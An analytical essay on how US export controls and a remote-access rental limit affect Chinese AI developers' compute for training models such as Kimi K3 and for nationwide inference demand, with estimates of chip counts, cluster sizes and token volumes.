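The limit of 12 million TPP applies to data centres in every foreign country, so it covers Tencent's chips in Japan. But nobody needs a licence merely to ship chips to Japan, so the check there depends on what the supplier knows and is willing to report. In Malaysia, BIS can ask questions before a local company receives any chips. Chinese customers who want to hide their involvement therefore have a reason to look for providers outside the five countries.

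The government says it will watch for this. Besides adding countries to the list, it has threatened consequences for those that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. It can also blacklist the companies involved. These threats are probably more effective against small exporters than against Japan, a close ally whose companies supply essential materials and machines for chipmaking.

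The biggest gap is in the United States, where neither selling chips to a data centre nor renting them to ByteDance counts as an export. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also build data centres in the US and use them from abroad. BIS's announcement of the rule refers only to data centres in "third countries", which leaves unclear whether the rule covers those in the US. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap, because a login from Beijing would count as remote access wherever the chips were.

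Chinese companies might still find it hard to move their rentals to the US. Rental capacity was already scarce in early 2026, and American cloud companies depend on the government for contracts and export licences, so they may turn down large Chinese customers voluntarily. But under the present rules, an American provider can lawfully rent chips in Texas to a Chinese company that has lost access to chips in Johor.

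### Enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether the US government has the capacity to enforce the rule. BIS's workload will certainly grow, because it now has to assess local buyers in five more countries, existing data centres that want to keep their Chinese customers, and new rentals above the limit. Each decision may require it to work out who really owns a company and who will use its chips. If BIS lacks the staff to do this quickly, the delays will also hurt honest buyers, who cannot receive their chips without a licence.

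Detecting violations could take longer than granting licences. The US began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not blacklist it until November 2026, even with help from Singapore and an audit by Nvidia. In that time, a customer could get most of the benefit of renting the chips.

BIS can change how companies behave without finding every violation. A data centre operator that depends on Nvidia chips risks its whole business if BIS catches it breaking the rule, and its lenders know this. Foreign governments can also act faster than American investigators, as Malaysia did when it reportedly told its data centres to cut off blacklisted companies within a day. The rule is therefore likely to work best against operators of large, well-known clusters, which need bank loans and a steady supply of new chips, and least well against small providers that have already bought everything they need.

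## Effects on training large models

Chinese companies together have far more computing power than they would need to train any model they have released. A chip shortage can still slow them down, because the chips are spread across many companies and the final training run is only a small part of the work that goes into a model. The shortage limits the size of the largest clusters and the number of experiments a developer can run, and it delays the developer's next model.

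### The arithmetic of a training run

Four quantities determine how much computation a training run involves:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Those chips would be less than 4% of the 2.85 million H100-equivalents that China can use, by ChinaTalk's count.

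No Chinese developer is known to have trained a model that large. Developers rarely publish the number of operations used in training, but it is roughly six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. They are a small share of all parameters in a "mixture of experts", now the usual design for large models. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier model by Moonshot AI, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

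Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes 35 trillion tokens, the figure the delivery company Meituan gave for its model LongCat 2.0. The table shows how many H100s each training run would occupy for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The fourth row is a hypothetical model with 800 billion active parameters, also trained on 35 trillion tokens.

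| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 960 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7,700 |
| 800 billion active parameters | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 54,000 |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 |

Kimi K3's final run would have needed about 0.3% of China's computing power for three months. But it would exceed the November 2026 limit on unlicensed rentals. On 757 H100s, K2 would take just under four months to train and K3 would take two and a half years.

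### The largest clusters

A large training run needs its chips in one place, so the size of a country's biggest clusters matters as well as its total number of chips. The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of that computing power, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

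Cottier and Bye, who work at Epoch AI, based their estimate on satellite images. They identified the cooling units at each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. They left out one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. The other two zones contain four apparently complete buildings with room for up to 286 megawatts of computers. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour suggested that three of the four were running.

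Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The upper end would be only 13% of Colossus 2. The fourth building should bring the campus to 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI expects 141,000 in early 2028, when Meta plans to have 3.7 million at a single site in the United States.

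Horinger also uses power inefficiently. It gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,200 at the DayOne campus in Malaysia, which uses Nvidia chips. China has plenty of electricity, so this matters less than it would in America.

Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger in size. An earlier list by Epoch AI gave 130,000 H100-equivalents for Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, which seems inconsistent with that ranking but makes little difference to the comparison with Colossus 2. The DayOne campus, with an estimated 584,000, is several times larger than any of them. If Chinese companies rent much of it, their largest cluster is outside China and the November rule could apply to it.

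DeepSeek plans a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The cluster would equal about 82,000 H100s, nearly the same as Horinger's current capacity. It would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has other customers and is short of memory, so filling the order could take more than a year, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). The site could eventually draw a gigawatt. DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

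Cluster size does not yet explain much about the models Chinese developers have released. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does as much training work as eight to ten Ascend 910Cs. If so, Horinger's 910Cs are equivalent to about 30,000 H100s for training. If they were linked together and did no other work, they could finish K3's final run in three to four weeks. The largest run in the table would take nine to eleven months. China's clusters therefore start to seriously limit training at roughly ten times K3's scale.

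### Experiments and divided resources

Most of the computing power that goes into a model is used before the final training run. A developer tests designs and datasets on smaller models, and many of these tests lead nowhere. Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of the total. On that assumption, all the work on K3 would have occupied about 9,500 H100s for a year, not counting the chips that serve users.

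American developers have much more room for this work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
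| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips in mid-2026, most of them only a couple of months old, according to leaked minutes of a meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Zhang reported on the minutes in July in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed them, and Bloomberg has not verified the transcript that circulated online (Fortune, 2026). But DeepSeek paused a second funding round, partly because reports about the meeting frustrated Liang, which suggests that at least some of the leak is real.

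If the figure is right, DeepSeek had 0.7% of China's computing power, and half a year earlier OpenAI already had 87 times as much as DeepSeek. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek gets comparable results with about a twentieth of the computing power of the leading American companies. Epoch AI estimates that even SpaceXAI had about 30 times as much as DeepSeek, so Liang may have meant only the computing power used for training.

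Liang also complained that China has far too many companies building foundation models, while the United States has "maybe three", according to a partial transcript published by The Low Down (2026). Each Chinese company repeats much of the same work, so China's total chip supply is a poor guide to what its best developer can do. The country could train much larger models without more chips if its companies merged or pooled their clusters. They haven't done so partly because of commercial rivalry, not export controls.

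Interconnects argues that Chinese developers can give a larger share of their chips to training because AI use took off later in China. By comparison, OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and serving users in 2025. This partial advantage for Chinese developers disappears when a model becomes popular. Three days after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions because demand was close to its capacity (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). The company said it would devote "all available computing resources" to existing subscribers.

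The growing role of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, raises the number of chips a Chinese developer needs but makes it less important that they are all powerful. Moonshot used 51 million small virtual machines to train K3 on tasks that involve using a computer, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, which is inference. A developer can do that part on weaker chips and at several sites, and save its best cluster for the rest.

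### Training on Huawei chips

DeepSeek is reluctant to train on its planned Ascend cluster, even though the cluster would be big enough on paper. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete K3's final run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and time lost to failures. Based on the 49-day estimate, 160,000 of the chips would need about 15 days. The same run would take five days on 50,000 GB300s.

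Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips for training had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training as long as they can get them. Failures waste a lot of computing time in large runs because one faulty machine can hold up thousands of others.

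DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, and Reuters reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training, though it is unclear which part. A Huawei-led team later used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training refines a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens, and usually takes far less computation than pre-training. The run is good evidence that the chips' software works for large models, but it used too few chips to show much about runs that need tens of thousands.

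Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is much stronger evidence. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese chips and never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. It did not name the chips but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests something like Huawei's old 910B. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days. About 8,800 H100s could have done the same work in that time, so Meituan needed nearly six chips to match each H100. It also had to design the model around the chips' small memory.

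In outside tests, LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models. The chips could be the reason, but Meituan is also a less experienced developer, and LongCat used less than half as much computation as K3. A Chinese company can evidently pre-train a model at this scale on domestic chips, but it is less certain that it could match K3 this way. Cunningham thinks the whole development program would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year.

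Liang seems to regard training on Huawei chips as something for the future. According to the minutes, as reported in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to bigger companies. Liang reportedly said those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support the domestic industry. If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI developer, still relied on restricted Nvidia chips in 2026 and saw Huawei's as a supplement.

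### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that export controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind the frontier. A week before its release, according to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". K3 then beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of economically valuable tasks and came second to Claude Fable 5 on another test of office work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). It also topped a coding leaderboard. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, so it was not competing mainly on price.

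Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) is more modest about the model than many commentators were, conceding that it trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical work. Its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, is exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. By that measure, K3 was a large step because nobody in China had released a model that big before, but it did not speed up the country's progress.

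Better methods account for part of the improvement. Moonshot says that changes to the model's design, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, so it needed only 40% of the computation to reach the same quality. But K3 probably also used about eight times as much computation. Together, these gains are equivalent to a 20-fold increase in computation, and on a logarithmic scale the extra computation contributes about 70% of it. If Moonshot trained K3 on only as much data as K2, the share falls to 56%. K3 therefore doesn't show that efficiency can replace chips, because Moonshot also got many more chips.

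Many of those chips were probably outside China. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3's development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The White House has also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted servers. K3 is therefore good evidence that the controls, with all their gaps, did not prevent a near-frontier model, but much weaker evidence about what Moonshot could do if the gaps closed.

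A shortage of chips probably pushed Moonshot towards efficiency. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). Efficiency gains help a company with few chips keep up only until its rivals adopt them. Moonshot publishes many of its methods, so American developers can copy them and apply them on far larger clusters.

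Later releases show how much developers can gain without another large pre-training run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3 but scored 3.5 points higher on Japanese financial certification exams, a gain that *JFinBench* (2026) attributes to post-training. Cunningham reports that post-training also improved DeepSeek's small V4-Flash model enough to beat an earlier version of the larger V4-Pro on several tests. Because post-training can run partly on Huawei chips, such gains should be among the last to stop in a shortage of Nvidia chips.

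### Measuring the gap

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes two ways to express how far Chinese models trail American ones. The backward-looking gap is the time since the best American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. Most published figures are backward-looking, because forward-looking ones require a forecast.

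The backward-looking gap shrinks on the day a Chinese company such as Moonshot releases a model, then grows until the next Chinese release. A measurement taken in the week after K3 came out would have shown an unusually small gap. The gap also depends on which test is used, and comparing public models leaves out whatever American companies have built but not released.

Liang reportedly estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind and hoped to narrow the gap to three to six months. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a company with a twentieth as much capacity would be about 26 months behind if progress depended on computing power alone. If Liang's figures are right, DeepSeek makes up 8 to 14 of those months in other ways, including using more efficient methods and learning from what its competitors have already done.

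The gap in computing power can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If both sides quadruple their computing power every year, the follower stays the same number of months behind, but the absolute difference also quadruples. This growing gap matters little for whether a Chinese model can pass a given exam, but it greatly affects how many experiments each side can run in the meantime.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

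In November 2026, Reuters and The Information reported that two Chinese developers might release their next models later than planned. Z.ai had intended to release GLM-5.5 that month but was now aiming for the end of the year, and new US restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. At Moonshot, the interval between top models could grow from six months to twelve or more if the company lost all its computing power abroad. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. The reporting relies entirely on anonymous insiders.

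Z.ai delayed its model from November to December, but the rule on remote access is unlikely to have caused this. A model due in November would normally have finished most of its training before 19 November, and existing rentals can continue until February. The rule could explain a further delay into 2027, but that hasn't happened yet.

Moonshot's longer interval is a worst-case forecast, but it indicates how much the company relies on foreign data centres. If the same model would take twice as long without them, they must supply about half the computing power that Moonshot uses for development. That seems plausible, since Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that the company was looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud providers in early November.

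K4's planned size makes the problem harder. According to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026), Moonshot wants K4 to be significantly larger than K3 and was seeking more Blackwell chips for it in July. If the training computation rose eightfold again, K4's final run would need about 62,000 H100s for 90 days, or 25,000 B200s. A single data centre with that many B200s would be 74 times over the rental limit. Moonshot could avoid a delay by making K4 smaller, so the rule's effect on Moonshot can't be judged from K4's release date alone.

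### Money, talent and distillation

Chinese developers lack money as well as chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Companies with so little money would have trailed even if Nvidia could sell them anything they wanted. DeepSeek earned only about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Information, while OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to computing power for the year.

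Money became less of a problem for the best-known companies in 2026. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round, and Moonshot's latest round grew to $3.5 billion. By December, both had more money than they could spend on available computing power, according to the summary of Leong's (2026) interview with The Information's Asia bureau chief, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had been in that position for much longer, as their huge orders for weakened Nvidia chips show.

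The two shortages are also hard to separate because export controls raise the price of computing power in China. Liang reportedly said that the largest American models have about 800 billion active parameters and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. At the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour, the final run in the table above would cost about $270 million, or $1.4 billion if experiments raised the total computation fivefold. But buying 54,000 H200s at October's mainland price would cost about $6 billion, excluding a building, networking and electricity. Liang's claim therefore looks roughly right for a company that has to own its chips in China, but wrong for one that can rent freely abroad.

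Talent seems to be a smaller obstacle. Liang said the shortage of AI engineers was temporary and had already eased. Moonshot built K3 with roughly 300 employees, and Interconnects credits much of its success to the team's culture and skill. Talent also depends on chips, because researchers learn by running experiments. The Kimi team was shocked when the Interconnects author joked that an OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-equivalents to work with.

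Liang's explanation isn't consistent. At one point in the minutes, Liang attributes all differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. In the published transcript, however, Liang attributes the gap in post-training mainly to high-quality labelled data, and says the bottleneck is time rather than money or chips. Liang thought China could largely solve this within a year, and half of DeepSeek's core researchers were reportedly labelling data. The broader claim about computing power deserves some scepticism, also because Liang was speaking to investors, who would rather hear that a company lacks chips than that it lacks ideas.

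Developers can get such data cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of using millions of exchanges with its models for this purpose, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A developer that copies good answers benefits from some of the computing power and labour that went into the American model, so it does not need to pay experts to write those answers or use as many chips to find them through reinforcement learning.

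Distillation can hardly replace pre-training. Ten million exchanges of 5,000 tokens each would total 50 billion tokens, about 0.14% of the data LongCat was trained on. They would matter mostly in post-training, where a small amount of good data can greatly change a model's behaviour. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind the coding leaderboard, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by distilling American ones. K3 ranked first, ahead of the models it would most likely have copied, which supports that view, though a distilled model can outperform its source on a narrow task with further training by its developer.

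American companies have been making distillation harder, and KIberblick lists this alongside the chip rules as a cause of the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. Because the two measures arrived at about the same time and affect the same companies, a late or disappointing model in early 2027 would not by itself show which measure had worked.

### What would distinguish the explanations

The size of the next models would be better evidence of the main constraint than their release dates. If the main constraint is chips, K4 should use less pre-training computation than Moonshot planned, or take much longer to train. If the crackdown on distillation matters more, K4 could be as large as planned but improve less on coding and office tasks, which depend heavily on post-training. Moonshot published the number of active parameters and training tokens for K2. If it does the same for K4, outsiders can estimate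 how much computation pre-training used.

Meituan trained LongCat on domestic chips, so the rule on remote access should hardly affect its next model, while obstacles to distillation could affect it as much as any other developer. This makes it a useful comparison with Moonshot. If Moonshot slows down while Meituan keeps improving at its usual pace, chips are the more likely cause, but if both slow down, obstacles to distillation become a more plausible explanation. The comparison would be more reliable if Meituan had said more about its data, and less reliable if it also switched to rented Nvidia chips.

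BIS's licensing decisions may provide a better test of how chip access affects model quality. Suppose BIS lets one Chinese company keep a large cluster abroad and refuses another of similar skill and wealth. If the quality of their models then diverges, chip access is the obvious explanation, as long as BIS did not choose the companies based on model quality.

How DeepSeek uses its $7.4 billion is the clearest evidence of whether money is the main constraint. If it is, DeepSeek should be able to expand its training within a year of raising the funds. If DeepSeek instead leaves much of the money unspent, or pays several times the American price for the same chips, then supply is the problem. The rent in Moonshot's disputed lease in Qingyang, about four and a half times the American rate, already suggests a supply problem. It is one contract, and Moonshot denies it, but a premium of that size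 would make little sense if Chinese developers could get enough good chips elsewhere.

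## Effects on AI use across the Chinese economy

A developer trains a model once, but the finished model uses computing power every time someone asks it a question. A country short of chips can therefore build an excellent model without being able to run it for every office, factory and phone that could use it. Providers can spread inference over many small sites and use weaker chips for part of it, so the total amount of usable hardware limits use across the economy, and the size of the largest cluster hardly matters.

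"Token factories", data centres that sell model output by the token, can be small. Beijing's first can process 1.4 trillion tokens a day, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026). At the efficiency DeepSeek reported in 2025, that would take about 3,300 Nvidia H800s.

### The workload estimate

The day after Zakaria's count of chips came out, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, which adds up the work that Chinese companies' chips do. The two analysts did not share their numbers beforehand. The second estimate starts with the chips that are busy with inference at any given moment:

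| Workload | Busy chips (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Companies using models through cloud services | 50,000 |
| Surveillance, military, industrial and other uses | 45,000 |
| Recommendation systems of shops and video apps | 30,000 |
| Casual chatbot users | 1,000 |
| Regular users, video generation, users abroad and the rest (by subtraction) | 111,000 |
| All inference | 237,000 |

Providers need more inference chips than they use on average, because demand falls at night and they keep some capacity for sudden peaks. ChinaTalk assumes that 55% of installed inference chips are busy at any moment, which gives 431,000 installed chips. It adds 128,000 for training, for a minimum of about 558,000. It then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use, which gives a total of 2.8 million acquired chips. The total would be 1.9 million if 30% were in use and 5.6 million if 10%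 were.

ChinaTalk's last step seems to count idle chips twice. It divides 558,000 chips by 20%, the share of chips in use at any given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. If the training work is spread evenly over the year, about 271,000 chips are busy at a time, and dividing that by 20% gives a total of 1.4 million. The close match between ChinaTalk's total and Zakaria's 2.85 million is therefore weak support for either number.

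Some of the category estimates are also uncertain. ChinaTalk says it trusts its surveillance and military figure least, because China has 600 to 700 million cameras and outsiders don't know how much of their footage goes to data centres. It bases its figure for companies on OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year, and some 9,000 use more than 10 billion each. ChinaTalk converts these into chips at 0.8 million tokens per H100 per hour, adds guesses for other American providers, and assumes that Chinese companies need 40% of the American total.

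The conversion rate of 0.8 million tokens per chip per hour may suit OpenAI's models, but it is far too low for Chinese use in general. ChinaTalk's own figures for casual use (300 million people each using 1,000 tokens a day, served by 1,000 chips) imply 12.5 million tokens per chip per hour. At the lower rate, the 140 trillion tokens a day that the Chinese government reported for March 2026 would need 7.3 million H100s, two and a half times Zakaria's total.

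ChinaTalk's figure for training, by contrast, now looks too low at about 298 million H100-hours a year for the whole country. If Kimi K3's final training run used a fifth of the computing power that went into the model, K3 alone needed about 83 million H100-hours.

Even a perfect workload estimate would miss part of the effect of the export controls, because it counts only the requests that providers served. If a bank wants to run an AI assistant for every customer but cannot get the computing capacity, the estimate omits that unmet demand. A low estimate could mean that Chinese companies want little AI, or that they want a lot and cannot get it. Prices and rationing are better evidence of which is true.

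### How many chips China's tokens need

Token counts allow a simpler calculation. DeepSeek published statistics for one day in late February 2025 from the service that ran its V3 and R1 models, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. Over 24 hours, an average of 1,814 H800s handled 608 billion tokens of input and wrote 168 billion tokens of output:

776 billion tokens ÷ 1,814 chips ≈ 428 million tokens per chip per day

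An outside test suggests that DeepSeek's figure for tokens processed per chip is realistic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports running the same kind of model on H100s and processing 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second on every eight chips. That is about 806 million tokens per chip per day, nearly twice DeepSeek's figure. But the test ran at full load, while DeepSeek had to keep chips ready for real users who came and went.

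The table applies DeepSeek's rate to Chinese token volumes. The two figures for June 2026 come from *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site 观察者网.

| Date and type of count | Tokens a day | H800s needed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, official | 100 trillion | 234,000 |
| March 2026, official | 140 trillion | 327,000 |
| June 2026, official core count | 175 trillion | 409,000 |
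| June 2026, broad count | 500 trillion | 1,170,000 |

The jump from 140 trillion in March to 500 trillion in June comes mostly from a change in definition. Use grew by a quarter in those three months on the official core count.

Both counts are hard to trust. ByteDance said its Doubao models alone handled 180 trillion tokens a day in June, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). That exceeds the official core count for the whole country, so the core count must exclude some of ByteDance's traffic.

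The broad count comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Its October report put June's 500 trillion at nearly four times the volume of December 2025, according to 科学网's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026). That implies a broad count of a little over 125 trillion for December, not far above the official 100 trillion. Either uses outside the official count grew more than tenfold in half a year, or CAICT began counting more things.

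How scarce chips appear to be depends heavily on which count is used. Zakaria estimated the chips inside China at 1.82 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026. Token processing would use 22% of them on the core count, leaving plenty for training, recommendation systems and growth. On the broad count it would use 64%, and China would be fairly close to its limit.

### Agents, caching and longer reasoning

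DeepSeek's figures are from early 2025, when people mostly used language models to chat. Since then, the fastest-growing use has been agents, which are programs that work through long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. According to the Shanghai article, a simple chat answer uses about 1,000 tokens and a day's work by a coding agent uses 7 million. A 90-second episode of an AI-generated drama uses 5 to 10 million.

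Demand for AI chips depends much more on what people do with AI than on how many people use it. If China's 700 million generative AI users each asked ten simple questions a day, they would use 7 trillion tokens daily, which about 16,000 H800 chips could handle. Ten million coding agents would use 70 trillion tokens daily and need 164,000 of these chips.

However, agents need less computation than their token counts suggest, because they reread the same instructions and documents at every step. A provider can cache the results of earlier reading and skip most of the computation. In DeepSeek's data, 342 billion of the 608 billion input tokens came from the cache. DeepSeek's later prices give an idea of the saving. Before it introduced peak-hour pricing in 2026, it charged 6 yuan for a million output tokens from its V4 models and 0.025 yuan for a million cached input tokens.

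The next table treats cached tokens as free and recalculates the number of chips for 500 trillion tokens a day.

| Share of all tokens from the cache | Tokens left to process | H800s needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 trillion | 2.1 million |
| 44%, as at DeepSeek in 2025 | 280 trillion | 1.2 million |
| 80% | 100 trillion | 420,000 |

Longer reasoning, by contrast, increases the number of chips needed. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and output tokens take more chip time than input tokens. Output was 22% of DeepSeek's tokens. If that share doubled and the total number of tokens stayed the same, the number of chips needed would rise, but it would at most double.

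Models have also grown. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, almost three times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Agents often work with very long texts, which fill the chip's memory and leave less room to serve several users at once. For each token that DeepSeek's models wrote in 2025, they had about 5,000 earlier tokens in memory, whereas nearly half the models that CAICT monitored in 2026 accept up to a million.

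Better software offsets some of this. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), a report based on state television, describes a system that uses one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers. The system serves 75% more requests on the same hardware. DeepSeek already divided the work this way in 2025, so the gain is available mainly to less efficient providers.

Together, these factors could easily halve or double the figure of 1.2 million chips. The calculation can show that China has enough hardware for the tokens it processes now, but not how many more tokens people would use if chips were plentiful.

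### Evidence of a shortage

The companies that sell computing power have said publicly that they lack chips. In November 2025, Tencent told investors that its 2025 equipment spending would be lower than forecast because of the supply of AI chips. Later that month, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could not install servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders. Executives have some incentive to blame suppliers for disappointing results, but Alibaba had little because its cloud business was growing quickly.

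Providers have also turned customers away. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it was short of servers, and Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after K3's release. Both suspensions followed a sudden rise in popularity, which could overwhelm a company in any country. They are better evidence that these two companies had no spare capacity than that China as a whole lacked chips.

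Price rises were much more widespread in 2026. In March, Alibaba Cloud raised prices for some AI computing and storage products by up to 34%, Baidu announced increases of about 5% to 30% for AI computing, and Tencent raised prices for some models on its agent platform by more than 400%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba, Baidu raise AI service prices as computing demand climbs*. Tencent also raised AI computing prices by 5% in May, according to CnTechPost's *Surging AI demand forces Tencent Cloud to increase computing service fees* (2026).

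Export controls explain only part of the price increases. Caixin Global (2026) cites a worldwide surge in memory chip prices, with one common type up 1,800% in 2025. Prices also rose for American customers, with the rent for an H100 increasing by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. But Alibaba also raised prices for capacity on its own Zhenwu chips (Cheng, 2026, *China's cloud giants cite exploding AI demand as prices hiked*), which suggests that Chinese-made chips were not plentiful enough to relieve the pressure on prices.

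Prices for the models themselves rose even more. CAICT, which converts different price lists to a common basis, found that the Chinese average rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026 (presumably per million tokens). Securities Daily's *词元涨价之后 谁在为AI付费？* (2026) found that the best models accounted for most of the increase, while small ones stayed cheap. Moonshot charged 100 yuan per million output tokens for K3, more than three times the price of its previous model. But K3 is far larger, so the higher price partly reflects a better product that costs more to provide.

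DeepSeek's peak-hour pricing is more informative because the product stays the same. At busy times, a million output tokens from its V4 models now cost 27 yuan instead of 6. A company with spare chips would have no reason to push customers towards the night. However, Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had announced in the spring that it would cut the price of V4-Pro to a quarter. If 6 yuan was the reduced price, the original was 24, so the peak price is only slightly higher than the price before the cut.

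Other providers were still offering low prices. China Mobile sold a package with an AI agent and 50 million tokens for about 60 yuan a month, or at most 1.2 yuan per million tokens. Wang and Ma (2026) reported in *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* that Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek offered discounts of up to 50% on selected products during the November shopping festival. Such offers don't prove that these companies have chips to spare, because they may be selling below cost to win customers, but it would be odd to advertise tokens to the general public during a severe shortage.

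CAICT found that users of Chinese models waited 1.26 seconds for the first token in August 2026, up from an average of 0.78 seconds in 2025, but the models then generated text twice as fast as before. Foreign models generated text faster still but took 2.08 seconds to start, so waiting times are weak evidence about the effects of export controls.

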